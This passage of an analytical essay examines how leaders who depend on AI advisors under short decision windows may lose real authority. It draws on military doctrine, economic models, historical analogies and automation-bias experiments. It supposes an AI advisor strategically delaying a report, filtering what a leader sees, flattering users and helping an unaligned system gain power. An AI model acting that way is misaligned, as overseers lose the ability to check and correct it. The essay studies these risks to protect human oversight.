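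They predict that in battle the cycle will shrink to fractions of a second, and that the side with more autonomous decision-making will have the "decisive edge". At the strategic level, they expect AI to analyse data from the whole theatre almost instantly, so that the commander can act faster than the enemy can respond. The commander is still a person, but almost everything she knows about the war has passed through an AI. In an article for NDU Press (2021), Husain described the eventual result as minimal human control over most decisions, which is the danger in the delegation trap.

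Allen and Husain illustrate their thesis with two imagined attacks on American destroyers. In the first, set in 2018, a swarm of autonomous weapons cripples the ship within minutes because the crew can't react in time. In the second, set in 2027, AI detects the attack and the ship survives. Its captain reflects that nearly every step that needed a human put the ship at risk. But he already has permission to fire, and his only aim is to save his ship. The story shows that delay could be fatal when everyone agrees what to do, but it doesn't show that leaders should hurry when they are still deciding what they want.

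### Speed as official policy

In its January 2026 AI strategy, the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, describes military AI as a race and concludes that "speed wins" (Department of War, 2026). The phrase mainly refers to how quickly the armed forces adopt and update AI. For example, the strategy calls for deploying the latest models within 30 days of public release.

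The strategy also tells senior staff to accept that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". It doesn't define alignment or give evidence for the comparison, and both omissions matter to anyone worried about a misaligned advisor. Frequent model updates could add to the problem by giving commanders little time to learn where one model goes wrong before the next replaces it.

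Agent Network, one of the strategy's seven main projects, is meant to support everything from planning a campaign to carrying out an attack. According to the Department of War, its AI agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options "within seconds", but do not select or strike targets on their own. MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* adds that the agents will recommend courses of action. Agent Network would therefore do everything an AI advisor does except carry out the choice. The department's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, says human judgment will remain at the centre of every targeting decision. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) reports continuing concern about how much power such agents will have.

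The department is also moving towards more autonomous weapons. In December 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported on plans for a new command that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had proposed two months earlier.

Chinese military writers have made similar predictions. *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (Johnson, 2022) describes an article in *PLA Daily*, the official newspaper of China's armed forces, which predicts that AI will automate the OODA loop for autonomous weapons and that machines will increasingly replace human observation and judgment. The article also stresses training and the way people and machines work together. A newspaper article is weaker evidence of official policy than the American strategy. The online defence magazine *War on the Rocks* reports that Chinese procurement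 documents describe AI decision support partly as a way to compensate for perceived weaknesses among officers. An army that buys AI for this reason may have particular trouble checking the AI's output, because the officers who would check it are the ones the army considers weak.

### What the trials and the wars measured

The best-known figures come from the US Air Force's DASH experiments, a series of wargames held in 2025. In one, American, Canadian and British personnel competed against AI tools to plan responses to hypothetical combat problems. The AI tools took less than a minute and their plans scored 97 per cent for viability, while the people took about 19 minutes and their plans scored 48 per cent. *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* (Collins, 2026) also describes an earlier experiment in which two companies' systems produced more than 6,000 solutions to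 20 problems in an hour.

War on the Rocks reports that the 97 per cent score came from one company's tool, working on data the company had already cleaned and standardised. The trial lasted only two weeks. One operator called the AI's output an "80 percent solution", a starting point that experienced planners still had to finish.

The saving would matter if it carried over to a short window. In the earlier 72-hour example, people needed 96 hours for their analysis. If AI were 19 times as fast, it would need about five hours, three more than the example assumed. Those three hours make little difference in a 72-hour window, but in a 12-hour window they would cut the time for a human decision from five hours to two. This estimate also leaves out the time needed to prepare the data. In a contest between AI systems, finding out what is happening and which reports to believe could easily be most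 of the work.

The viability score is also narrow, because it measures only whether a plan could work with the fuel and forces available. A government choosing between two rival AI systems might have several workable options, such as cutting the power to either one, and still not know which to take.

The 6,000 solutions may also be too many to review. They amount to about 300 per problem, so a commander who spent ten seconds on each would need 50 minutes for a single problem. The systems ranked their solutions, and a commander in a hurry would probably look only at those near the top. The AI would then control the agenda through its ranking, however many options it produced.

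Evidence from actual operations comes from the Maven Smart System, a platform from the US company Palantir that combines battlefield data and helps to identify targets. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reports that the US military uses it in every regional command. Drawing on earlier research, *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that a US Army corps using Maven needed 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. It also reports a hundredfold reduction in the time needed for accurate targeting, which may partly reflect the saving in labour, since the staff shrank by the same ratio.

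In the 2026 war against Iran, US commanders reportedly received information for decisions in minutes instead of the hours or days it once took. Kahn and colleagues consider AI systems such as Maven a key part of how US forces attacked thousands of targets in a short period. This is good evidence that AI can speed up a large military organisation while officers continue to approve attacks. But the number of targets attacked doesn't show whether they were the right ones or whether the attacks brought the United States closer to its aims. The comparison with Iraq also spans two decades in which sensors, communications and weapons improved, so Maven may not account for the whole gain.

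### Orientation, prediction and judgment

Johnson argues that the enthusiasm for speed relies on a "simple" OODA loop that leaves out what Boyd cared about most. He doubts that AI can replace human orientation, because wars are unpredictable and an opponent may change the rules. There are also very few past cases to learn from. Nobody has data on how a nuclear war unfolds, or a conflict between AI systems too powerful for people to defeat, so an AI would have to learn about them from simulations.

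Some of the technical claims Johnson made in 2022 are now out of date. He describes systems that learn from fixed data and do well only at narrow tasks, whereas the AI agents that helped Hugging Face reconstruct the attack on its servers were investigating something new. But Johnson also asks when a state should seek peace, what it should sacrifice its soldiers' lives for, and what it should do if its allies disagree. More capable AI could describe the likely consequences of each choice much better than the systems he describes, but a government would still have to decide which consequences it could accept.

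In their paper on AI and military strategy, Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay similarly distinguish prediction, which uses data to fill in missing information, from judgment, which determines which outcomes matter and how much. They argue that AI makes prediction cheaper and human judgment therefore more valuable. For example, an AI advisor might quickly predict how soon a rival system can replace a lost data centre, but the government would still have to judge how many hospital blackouts it would risk to stop that system.

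Prediction and judgment are harder to separate in practice, because choosing which options to make predictions about already takes judgment. INSS, an institute at the US National Defense University, favours military AI but expects orientation to depend increasingly on machines. If Boyd was right that orientation shapes everything else, an AI that supplies it could greatly influence a decision that a person formally makes.

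White (2026), deputy director of a research centre at the US Army War College, thinks the loop is turning into a one-way path from prediction to action. At first, machines merge observing and orienting into a finished picture of the battlefield, as the F-35 fighter does when it projects combined sensor data onto the pilot's visor. Later systems also forecast what the enemy will do, and eventually they act on their own once their confidence in a forecast passes a threshold. People then decide only the conditions under which the machine acts. White says some air-defence systems already work this way, including Israel's Iron Dome, which predicts where an incoming threat will be and fires interceptors automatically.

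White objects mainly to the loss of feedback. A system that predicts what the enemy will do without understanding why may not detect that its model has stopped working, and an enemy could feed it false signals to provoke a predictable response. War on the Rocks raises a related concern that smaller headquarters staffs could become very efficient at processing false information. The faster side might therefore only make its mistakes sooner against an opponent who is good at deception.

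But acting without a separate decision can be consistent with Boyd's loop. Slightly East of New's *The OODA Loop and Lean* describes his final sketch of it, from 1995, in which orientation leads straight to action as well as to decisions. Experienced people often act this way. An article in the Dutch journal Militaire Spectator proposes replacing the OODA loop with one that starts from predictions, provided people look for signs that the predictions are wrong. This proposal differs from the path White fears in whether anyone looks for errors and has time to correct them. An air-defence crew learns within seconds whether its interceptor hit, but a government that helps one AI system defeat another might not learn for years whether it chose well.

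### From battles to strategic choices

Boyd did not expect senior commanders to work as fast as the people below them. In a passage Johnson quotes, he observes that the cycle takes longer at higher levels of an organisation. The lower levels' faster rhythm has to fit within the slower rhythm above them, or the system loses coherence.

A deadline also differs from a race. In a dogfight, each gain in speed over the opponent may help. But a government that has 72 hours to act and can do so in 31 doesn't need to do so in ten. It could spend the time that AI saves checking the AI's work.

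Organisations may find it hard to use the time in this way. In the 72-hour example, the leader's decision takes 24 of the 192 hours, or about 13 per cent, when people work alone. When AI does everything else, the decision takes 24 of 31 hours, or 77 per cent. It is then the most conspicuous source of delay, so anyone who wants the process to go faster will put pressure on the leader. White also expects the human decision to become the bottleneck at extreme speeds.

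US Army Cyber Command is trying to delegate to AI gradually. Its commander, Christopher Eubank, says a person currently checks all work by its AI agents, and the command will let the agents do more alone as they prove reliable. MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026) also reports that the Army is about to fund agents that detect and respond to cyber threats on their own. Cyber defence offers many chances to test an agent before trusting it further, but a contest between powerful AI systems might offer none.

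Limiting AI to tactical work might not protect leaders from the pressure either. Johnson argues that tactical decisions always have strategic effects. An automated defence that disabled a rival's network within seconds could start a conflict that the government had hoped to avoid, and its leader would then have to make a strategic decision quickly.

### How speed can shorten the window

Prioritizing speed can help create the emergencies that seem to justify it. Suppose two governments each need a day to prepare an attack and would notice each other's preparations at once, so each has a day to respond. One government then adopts AI that can prepare an attack in an hour. The other now has only an hour to respond, so it adopts similar AI, which leaves the first with only an hour too. Neither has gained a lasting advantage, and people on both sides have 23 fewer hours to talk or reconsider.

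This example is invented, but Johnson cites several scholars who expect the apparent benefits of striking first with AI to produce self-fulfilling spirals of this kind. White compares the danger to the "Flash Crash" of 6 May 2010, when he says competing trading algorithms erased roughly a trillion dollars of market value within minutes. He imagines one nuclear-armed state's AI misreading a faulty sensor and acting first, which triggers the other state's automated response before either leader knows a crisis has begun. The crash shows that automated systems can set each other off faster than people can intervene, but states have nothing like a stock market's volume of automated transactions, so it doesn't show how likely this is between them.

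White would have machines hold back by default when they are uncertain and require near-certainty before they act in an ambiguous crisis, though he would allow a lower threshold for urgent defence. These rules protect people only if the machine's confidence scores are reliable, and an enemy that can deceive the machine may be able to make it confident in a wrong judgment.

A government that recognises the spiral is still caught in it. If a rival can already attack within an hour, a leader who refuses AI help still has only an hour to respond. She could gain time by making her own systems less threatening, but only if the rival noticed and did the same.

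Some windows for action also close quickly for reasons that military doctrine can't change. For example, a rival AI system that has lost a data centre may find replacement capacity sooner if it plans faster, but it still has to connect the machines.

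## Does a leader who relies on an AI's analysis still make the decision?

A leader who depends on an AI to understand a crisis could reply that leaders have always depended on other people's analysis. A president's staff read the raw intelligence and work out how long the fuel will last, and she chooses among the options they bring her. Few people would say this makes her staff the real government. If she still makes the decision when people advise her, it isn't obvious why that would change when the adviser is an AI.

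This is the best answer to step 5 of the delegation trap, which says that whoever does the analysis has real authority. Taking advice is different from giving up a decision, but human staffs sometimes end up making decisions that formally belong to their leaders, and economists have studied when this happens.

### When the advisor's choice prevails

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) shows that someone can have the formal right to make a decision without actually controlling it. Shareholders have formal authority over a company's directors, but top executives may dominate the directors. Those executives often approve whatever their own divisions propose. A president likewise controls only a few of her government's decisions.

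In their model, a principal (here, the leader) and an agent (the advisor) consider several projects that look identical at first. Some would do serious harm, so neither will pick one blindly. Both investigate, and each learns either everything about the projects or nothing. The leader learns everything with probability *E*, and the advisor with probability *e*. If the leader learns everything, she picks the project she likes best, whatever the advisor says. If only the advisor does, it recommends its own favourite and she accepts, because on average that is better for her than doing nothing. If both learn nothing, they don't pick a project.

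The advisor's choice therefore prevails with probability (1 − *E*)*e*. The leader could have refused each time, so she keeps formal authority, but in those cases the advisor has real authority. Her expected gain, before the cost of learning, is

*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB*.

*B* is the value of her best option. The parameter *α* measures shared interests as the fraction of *B* she can expect when the advisor chooses.

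In this invented example, *B* is 100 and an AI advisor learns enough with probability 0.9. The leader learns enough to choose with probability 0.6 given plenty of time, but only 0.05 in a short window.

| Leader's chance of learning enough (*E*) | Cases in which the advisor's choice prevails | Her gain if *α* = 0.9 | Her gain if *α* = 0.3 | Her gain with no advisor |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.6 | 36% | 92.4 | 70.8 | 60 |
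| 0.05 | 85.5% | 81.95 | 30.65 | 5 |

The short window reduces the leader's authority by the same amount whichever advisor she has, but she loses only about a ninth of her gain if the advisor largely shares her interests and more than half if it doesn't. Losing authority is therefore different from losing good outcomes, and a leader might reasonably give up some authority to avoid worse outcomes.

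*Reframing AI Loss of Control* partly supports her. It defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and allows that people can lose control at one level while keeping it at a higher one. On this view, a leader whose hospitals keep running under a plan she never understood still controls what she cares about most. But the definition also requires her to be able to change her goals. If the plan gives one of the rival systems a permanent advantage, she has to notice in time to order something else, and an *E* of 0.05 makes that unlikely.

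The last column of the table shows why a leader in a hurry would find it hard to refuse advice. Even with the poorly matched advisor, she can expect six times what she could expect alone. This result requires *α* to be above zero, which Aghion and Tirole assume in the basic model. They acknowledge that an agent with full control might sometimes impose very bad decisions. If *α* were −1, a leader who accepted the advice in the short window could expect to lose 80.5. She would do much better to ignore the advisor, but to see that, she would have to know that its interests were opposed to hers.

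A leader can also use the model to identify which decisions to keep. Leaving aside the effect on the agent's motivation, Aghion and Tirole find that principals should delegate matters that are relatively unimportant to them, or on which they can trust the agent. They observe that companies often let divisions handle purchasing but keep long-term investment decisions at headquarters. Choosing which of two powerful AI systems to support would matter enormously, and the leader might have little evidence that she could trust her advisor. Both are reasons to make that decision herself, but the time pressure of a fast window pushes her to delegate it.

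### What a deadline does to checking

Aghion and Tirole also model urgency. A manager receives a proposal for a product that will become obsolete on a known date. She earns nothing while she checks the proposal, but she may discover a better option. The less time the product has before it becomes obsolete, the less she checks and the more likely she is to approve the proposal without learning whether it is the best option.

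In a simplified version, suppose each hour of checking gives her a steady 10 per cent chance of finding her best option, and *α* is 0.5. She should then stop checking when the product has ten hours left to earn money. That allows 62 hours of checking if it starts with 72 hours, but only two if it starts with 12. If *α* is 0.9, she should approve the proposal immediately in both cases, because each hour of delay costs more than she can expect to gain from checking.

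Delay may do less harm in a fast window. Cutting the power to a data centre might work as well in the last hour as in the first, in which case the leader should use all the time she has. She should hurry only if the rival system is getting stronger in the meantime. A leader who followed the manager's habits in such a crisis would approve the plan too early.

A leader could also ask her own staff to investigate while the AI is still working. She will then be better placed to question its report than if she had waited for it. Aghion and Tirole point out a similar problem with external examiners, who usually have to accept a thesis if they get involved only after it arrives.

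The timing of the report may be informative. An agent whose proposal would not suit the principal has a reason to delay it until she has little time to check it. Aghion and Tirole mention this possibility without modelling it, and suggest that a principal might respond by examining late proposals more closely. An advisor that reported an opening with six hours left might have found it late. But if the leader learned from records that the advisor had received the relevant data two days earlier, she would have good reason to distrust the plan.

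### How an AI advisor differs from a human staff

In the model, a principal who interferes less gets more effort from the agent, because she is less likely to overrule him. A busy manager can therefore sometimes do better by leaving her staff alone. There is no obvious reason for an AI advisor to put in less effort because someone checks its work, so a leader probably gains less by leaving it alone.

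Other parts of the comparison favour human staff. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) argues that economic theories of delegation only partly fit AI. Economists usually assume that agents have their own interests, which an employer can manage with incentives. An AI system may instead have acquired tendencies that differ from what its user wants and that incentives such as bonuses won't correct.

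Managers also rely on the understanding their staff gain from training, work and conversation. A manager can ask a subordinate whether he sees why something matters and correct him if he has misunderstood. An AI model can answer fluently too, but Baum and colleagues see no guarantee that the conversation will change how it behaves. They recommend writing down in advance the rules, values and limits that a human colleague would have absorbed, and when the AI must refer a matter back. After each use, people inspect the results and revise these instructions. This should work well for their example of an AI secretary that handles dozens of messages an hour, but less well for a contest that a government faces only once.

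A leader who relies on commercial AI also relies on the company that built it. In *Behavioural feasible set*, Park (2026) applies Aghion and Tirole's distinction between formal and real authority to AI, and concludes that a system which proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority while managers still sign off. Park, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, adds that developers train their models towards certain values, so customers can adjust a model's recommendations only within limits that they did not set and often can't see.

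Park tested this with 20 decisions, each with two options, and varied the circumstances to see whether models would change their recommendations. Meta's Llama model was much less able to change them after its values training than before, even when the circumstances gave legitimate reasons to switch. Commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic were at least about as rigid, although Park had no versions from before such training to compare them with. In a separate ranking task, the training also changed whose interests Llama ranked first.

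A strong default is especially hard to shift. Park calculates the change needed using Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. A model that recommends an option 99 per cent of the time must move about three times as far to reach an even split as one that recommends it 90 per cent of the time. Some of this rigidity is useful because it also stops models from recommending harmful actions. But if training made an advisor almost never recommend cutting off electricity, that training might have settled the government's main question before the leader heard about it. A human chief of staff could have the same reluctance, but the leader would probably know about it and could appoint someone else.

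### Messengers and drafters in imperial China

People can also shift real authority to an intermediary without meaning to. Niu (2026) argues in *The Chancellor Trap* that this happened repeatedly in imperial China, where emperors had the final say but couldn't read everything their officials sent them.

One of Niu's cases is the Tang dynasty after the An Lushan Rebellion in the eighth century. The regular bureaucracy was thorough but slow, so emperors used palace eunuchs to carry orders quickly to regional commanders. Over time the eunuchs gained the power to decide which reports the emperor saw first and which could wait. They could influence his decisions without falsifying anything. If a report of famine reached him after he had approved a military campaign, it could not affect that decision. Niu compares this with AI systems that search a large collection of documents and pass on only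 the highest-ranked results, so the user can't see what the search left out.

In Ming China, power shifted from the emperor to the officials who drafted his replies. In 1380, the Hongwu Emperor abolished the post of chief minister to concentrate power in his own hands, which left him with more documents than one person could handle. Grand secretaries came to read them and attach a proposed reply to each on a slip of paper. The emperor could approve the draft in red ink or write his own reply. Approving took little effort, whereas rejecting a draft meant working through the case and writing a new answer. According to a passage Niu quotes from the dynasty's official history, the emperor approved whatever the secretaries proposed and dismissed whatever they rejected.

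The secretaries in that passage might have been running the empire, or they might have been writing what they knew the emperor wanted. Aghion and Tirole warn that counting how often a principal overrules an agent can mislead, because agents may not propose what they expect her to refuse. It would be just as hard to tell who was deciding if a leader accepted nearly everything her AI advisor recommended.

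Niu's third case comes from the court of the Qin dynasty, where the minister Zhao Gao presented a deer to the emperor and called it a horse. Some officials agreed with him. He later had the officials who called it a deer prosecuted, and the others became too afraid to contradict him. Niu likens this to AI models that learn to agree with users because human raters reward agreeable answers. The comparison is strained, since Zhao Gao frightened officials into agreeing with him, while a flattering AI agrees with the ruler. But both can leave a ruler with no one to correct her mistakes.

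Niu chose these cases because each isolates one way for an intermediary to gain power. They show how it can happen, but not how often it does or how often emperors prevented it. The Tang and Ming arrangements also developed over long periods. The Ming case is still the most useful for thinking about a short window, because the advisor can gain power without ambition or deceit as long as approving a draft is much easier than replacing it. In a 12-hour window, a leader who rejected the AI's plan would have to find another before time ran out.

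Niu also presents statistical evidence, which is much weaker. Niu uses data from ten rich democracies from 2016 to 2024 to test whether countries that put more government services online had fewer publicly recorded AI failures. When a country's score for online services rose, a public database was less likely to list any AI incident there the following year. The main estimate misses the usual 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance. A second version passes it, but uses only 48 observations from six countries. Online services had no clear relationship with the number of incidents per person.

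Niu accepts that these figures can't distinguish hidden failures from genuine safety. A more basic problem is that neither the index nor the database measures whether officials follow AI advice. The index measures how well governments provide services online, and the database records AI failures of many kinds, so the results have almost no bearing on who makes a leader's decisions.

### Letting an AI match the rival's strategy

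A more ambitious reply is that people could leave strategy to an AI and still end up with at least as much power as if they had planned for themselves. *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, sets out an assumption that would make this possible. The name comes from a proof about certain games in which an extra move never hurts. The proof shows that the second player can't have a guaranteed winning strategy, because the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy herself.

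Christiano's assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has a similar strategy that would gain them about as much flexible influence. Flexible influence means resources, such as money or computing power, that people can later use for whatever they decide they want. The humans would rely on aligned AI to find and carry out the strategy. If a rival system gained power by acquiring data centres, their AI could do the same for them. They would not need to understand every move or settle all their goals during the contest, as long as they controlled the resources afterwards.

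Christiano uses this as an assumption for building other arguments and expects that it could fail, most obviously because people may not manage to build aligned AI. People may also care less about the long run than unaligned systems do, which would give those systems a one-time advantage in shaping it. Christiano is particularly worried that people will hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seems like a good idea at the time. Even if researchers knew how to align AI, plenty of people might not bother. A leader who has only hours to choose which system to support could easily hand resources to an unaligned one.

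Wei Dai, another writer on AI safety, argued in the comments that an AI that respects its user's mistakes will do worse than one that doesn't, especially if rivals exploit those mistakes. One common mistake is failing to understand a complex strategy, which may leave people unable to copy it. Christiano replied that users could give much broader instructions than "start a car company", such as to make money and ensure that the users stay in control of it. Dai objected that Christiano's earlier work described AI that followed much narrower wishes. He suspected that the proposal sounded safe when the wishes were narrow and competitive when they were broad.

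Christiano answered that the narrow versions were meant for one stage of training. The finished AI would learn from an even more capable system, which would know as much as unaligned AIs do about which resources are useful. It would also serve what users would want on reflection rather than only what they say now. He said this was necessary partly because a user can't always tell whether she is in control.

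A leader who must decide quickly and can't tell whether she is still in control has to trust that the AI has kept her in control. Dai distinguishes a plan whose reasons a person understands from one they can only evaluate with a scoring procedure, perhaps with help from other AIs. The leader could get a score within hours even if an explanation would take her weeks to absorb. She could still refuse a plan with a low score, but she would be relying on the procedure for much of the judgment.

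The assumption also compares an unaligned AI with a human group of similar size, which is a more equal contest than the delegation trap, where the government faces two systems it could not defeat. The government's advisor might identify exactly what a rival would do but lack the resources to do the same. Where the assumption does hold, it mainly protects outcomes, because people would keep their influence over the future even though an AI had made most of the choices that preserved it.

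### What separates advice from abdication

In Aghion and Tirole's model, the leader makes her own choice only when she has learned enough to make it. She therefore needs information from sources other than the advisor. If the AI reports that a rival system now depends on one data centre, she could call the electricity company and ask what its engineers see.

A leader may not have time to work out which plan is best, but she can still try to rule out the worst. Aghion and Tirole describe a case in which an uninformed principal refuses to approve anything until the agent proves that the proposal is not the one that would harm her. This works only when the principal can verify the proof. A leader could check meter readings within an hour, but probably not a claim about what a rival intends. Niu suggests that AI systems should also record which documents they found but left out, and why. Reviewers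 could then discover before a crisis that an advisor regularly left out evidence that supported negotiating.

Competing advisors can help a leader with what she can't check herself. Park cites economic research on advocates, who present evidence selectively but keep each other in check when the losing side can appeal. Niu proposes that an AI's recommendation come with a mandatory counter-argument and a recorded ruling between the two. A leader could have one AI argue for cutting the power and another for offering the rival system a deal, then ask each what the other had left out. She would learn less if both made the same errors or relied on the same data.

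The leader also needs time to refuse. Niu recommends mandatory delays before people approve high-risk decisions, but a two-hour delay would use up 40 per cent of the five hours available for the human decision in a 12-hour window. The delay would be worthwhile only if she could do something useful with it. If her staff had already prepared a fallback plan, she could reject the AI's proposal and still have the chance to act. Experiments are a better guide than economic theory to how well people use such time. A legal or ethical test of human control would have to consider more than whether she could have refused.

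Finally, she needs the power to replace the advisor. Aghion and Tirole describe arrangements in which an agent acts without prior approval and the principal can step in later with some difficulty or harm, as when a legislature impeaches a president. A principal will use that power only when the damage outweighs the difficulty and harm of intervening. The leader must be able to use it before the advisor helps the wrong AI system win. Hugging Face switched models while investigating the attack on its servers because another capable model was available to download. A government that had used one company's AI for years might find the change much harder, since its staff would have to learn the new model's weaknesses while time to act was running out.

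## How well do people judge AI advice when time is short?

A leader with five hours to decide can refuse an AI's plan, but being able to refuse protects her only if she rejects bad plans and accepts good ones. Psychologists have studied how people use automated advice in aviation, medicine and other fields, and a few experiments have varied how much time people get. The tasks in these experiments take seconds or minutes and have known right answers, so the experiments are a much better guide to how hurried people treat advice than to how a government would handle a contest between AI systems.

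### Trusting the machine too much or too little

*Automation bias* means relying on automated advice more than its accuracy warrants. It leads to errors of commission, in which a person acts on wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the system raised no alert. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) gives the example of two accidents involving the Patriot missile system that killed three people in 2003. The system's automated tracking and identification failed, and its operators were used to leaving it on its automated settings.

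People can also reject sound automated advice because they prefer their own judgment, which researchers call *algorithm aversion*. In 1988, the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. Kahn and colleagues report that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it with their own incorrect judgment. A leader who distrusts her AI advisor to avoid automation bias could make the same mistake.

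When time is short, errors of omission may be harder to prevent than errors of commission. If an advisor never reports an opening, the leader has no recommendation to question. Most experiments can't measure this because they test how people respond to a recommendation.

### Cadets and the public

Horowitz and Kahn tested about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Sweden. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary, judging by the shape of its wings and tail. They then usually received a recommendation from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers described some advisors as extensively tested and others as still in training, and made the recommendation right or wrong at random.

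People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20 per cent of the time. This rose to 25 per cent among people with a moderate background and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare the pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. Some of the advice was right, so changing an answer wasn't necessarily a mistake. Among people who had done badly when practising, the proportion of changes that fixed an error, rather than creating one, rose with knowledge of AI from around 50 per cent to nearly 70 per cent.

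Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They counted errors only in the easier rounds, in which people could check the aircraft against a guide. The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of these rounds and the comparison group in 9.0 per cent.

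Those percentages include trials in which the AI was right, so they understate how often people followed bad advice. Kahn and colleagues estimate that when the AI was wrong, cadets followed it 8.3 per cent of the time and the public 18.2 per cent, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge and opinions of AI.

The cadets did no better at accepting good advice. By the researchers' measure, algorithm aversion occurred in 44.4 per cent of the cadets' trials and 45.1 per cent of the public's. These figures seem far too high because they apparently include people who were right from the start and had no reason to change their answers. The 236 cadets each did five easier rounds, and four of the nine conditions included AI advice, so there should have been about 524 trials with AI advice. The percentages are based on 516 trials, nearly all of them, but random advice would have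 contradicted only about half of the cadets' answers. The experiment therefore doesn't show that people refuse good advice nearly half the time.

Kahn and colleagues think military education and training with AI may explain why the cadets followed less bad advice, but they can't prove it. The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52 per cent, barely better than guessing between two answers. Adjusting for practice scores did not remove the difference in how often the two groups followed bad advice. The public also took the survey in 2022, three years before the cadets, when people had less experience of AI tools.

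The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for an extensively tested advisor as for one still in training, whereas the public in the comparison group hardly distinguished between the two. Giving more weight to a well-tested advisor is a good habit if the tests resemble the situation in which people will use the advice. But a government's advisor might have passed thousands of tests on ordinary crises without being tested on a conflict between two AI systems that people can't defeat.

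A 12-minute survey taken for a little course credit also can't show how commanders behave in a crisis. The cadets worked alone, had a guide to the right answer and lost nothing if they got it wrong. A commander may be exhausted, responsible for many lives and facing an enemy who is trying to deceive her. Her organisation may also have told her to trust the system more than she should. Kahn and colleagues point out that this would cause errors even if she had no automation bias.

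The aircraft experiments don't isolate the effect of time either. People changed their answers about three percentage points more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds both cut the time to seven seconds and hid more of the aircraft.

### What happens when researchers add a timer

Researchers disagree about how settled the effect of time pressure is. Horowitz and Kahn regard it as well established. *Offloading Score* (2026) uses it to check a new measure of how much people depend on AI, on the reasoning that programmers with one hour for a task should score higher than programmers with four. But Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, describe the evidence as mixed, since some studies find that people rely on automation more when short of time and others find that they rely on it less.

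Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) ran the clearest test, reported in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*. They asked 316 people to prescribe medicines to imaginary aliens by following a set of logical rules. Half saw a timer with a recommended limit of 60 seconds per puzzle. One group had no AI help, a second saw the AI's recommendation at the start, a third saw it after giving their own answer, which they could then change, and a fourth received a random mix of these conditions. The best medicine scored 100 points and a second-best one 50. The AI averaged 70, and about 40 per cent of its recommendations were wrong or second-best.

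| Type of help | Score, no timer | Score, timer | Poor advice followed, no timer | Poor advice followed, timer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No AI | 66 | 51 | – | – |
| AI advice first | 77 | 74 | 41% | 59% |
| Own answer first, then AI advice | 79 | 76 | 36% | 44% |

When the AI's advice came first, the timer made people much more likely to follow poor advice. Since about 40 per cent of the advice was poor, the timer led to roughly seven more bad choices in every 100 puzzles. Even with the timer, though, people resisted 41 per cent of the poor advice.

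Under the timer, people working alone lost 15 points, while those with AI help lost only three. A leader who refused AI advice because she was in a hurry would avoid automation bias but might well make a worse decision. This result supports step 4 of the delegation trap, the claim that people who want to act in time need AI help.

An earlier experiment by Swaroop and colleagues makes the result less certain. The same 159 people worked with and without a timer in alternating five-minute blocks. When the AI's advice came first, they followed 51 per cent of the poor advice without the timer and 56 per cent with it, a difference that could easily be chance. The researchers noticed that people who had worked against the timer kept working quickly after it disappeared. If government officials behave the same way, treating every decision as urgent could lead them to check AI advice less carefully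 even when they have plenty of time.

Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. The experts did this first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimates. Half of the images in each session had a time limit. The AI improved their performance overall, but in about 7 per cent of cases it led an expert to abandon a correct judgment for a wrong one. Time pressure did not make these cases more common, but it made the resulting estimates less accurate.

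The experts gave the AI's estimate almost as much weight as their own, and more when they were short of time. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), which appears to draw on the same experiment, reports average reliance on the AI of 0.49 without time pressure and 0.55 with it, on a scale where 1 means adopting its advice completely. The experts' confidence hardly changed, from 3.65 to 3.63 out of 5, so a leader who is short of time might not be able to tell from her own confidence that she is relying more on the AI.

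When time is short, some of the advice would be numerical estimates like these. For example, an advisor might estimate that a rival system will find replacement capacity in 12 hours. If the true answer is three days, a hurried leader might adjust that estimate only slightly and rush a decision she had time to make properly.

### Does adding a person help?

Swaroop and colleagues note that newer studies usually find a person and an AI together less accurate than the AI alone, perhaps because people accept its mistakes and sometimes overrule it when it is right. Researchers had once expected the pair to outperform either one alone. In an experiment on logical reasoning questions in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), AI help made people 10 per cent more accurate but still left them 4 per cent below the AI.

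Swaroop and colleagues got a more hopeful result when they split participants in half by how often they followed poor advice. With AI help, the half who followed it less often scored higher than both the AI and people working alone, even with a timer. The other half did not beat the AI when timed. Because following poor advice less often naturally raises scores, the researchers also sorted participants using only the first half of the session and compared their scores in the second. The difference mostly remained.

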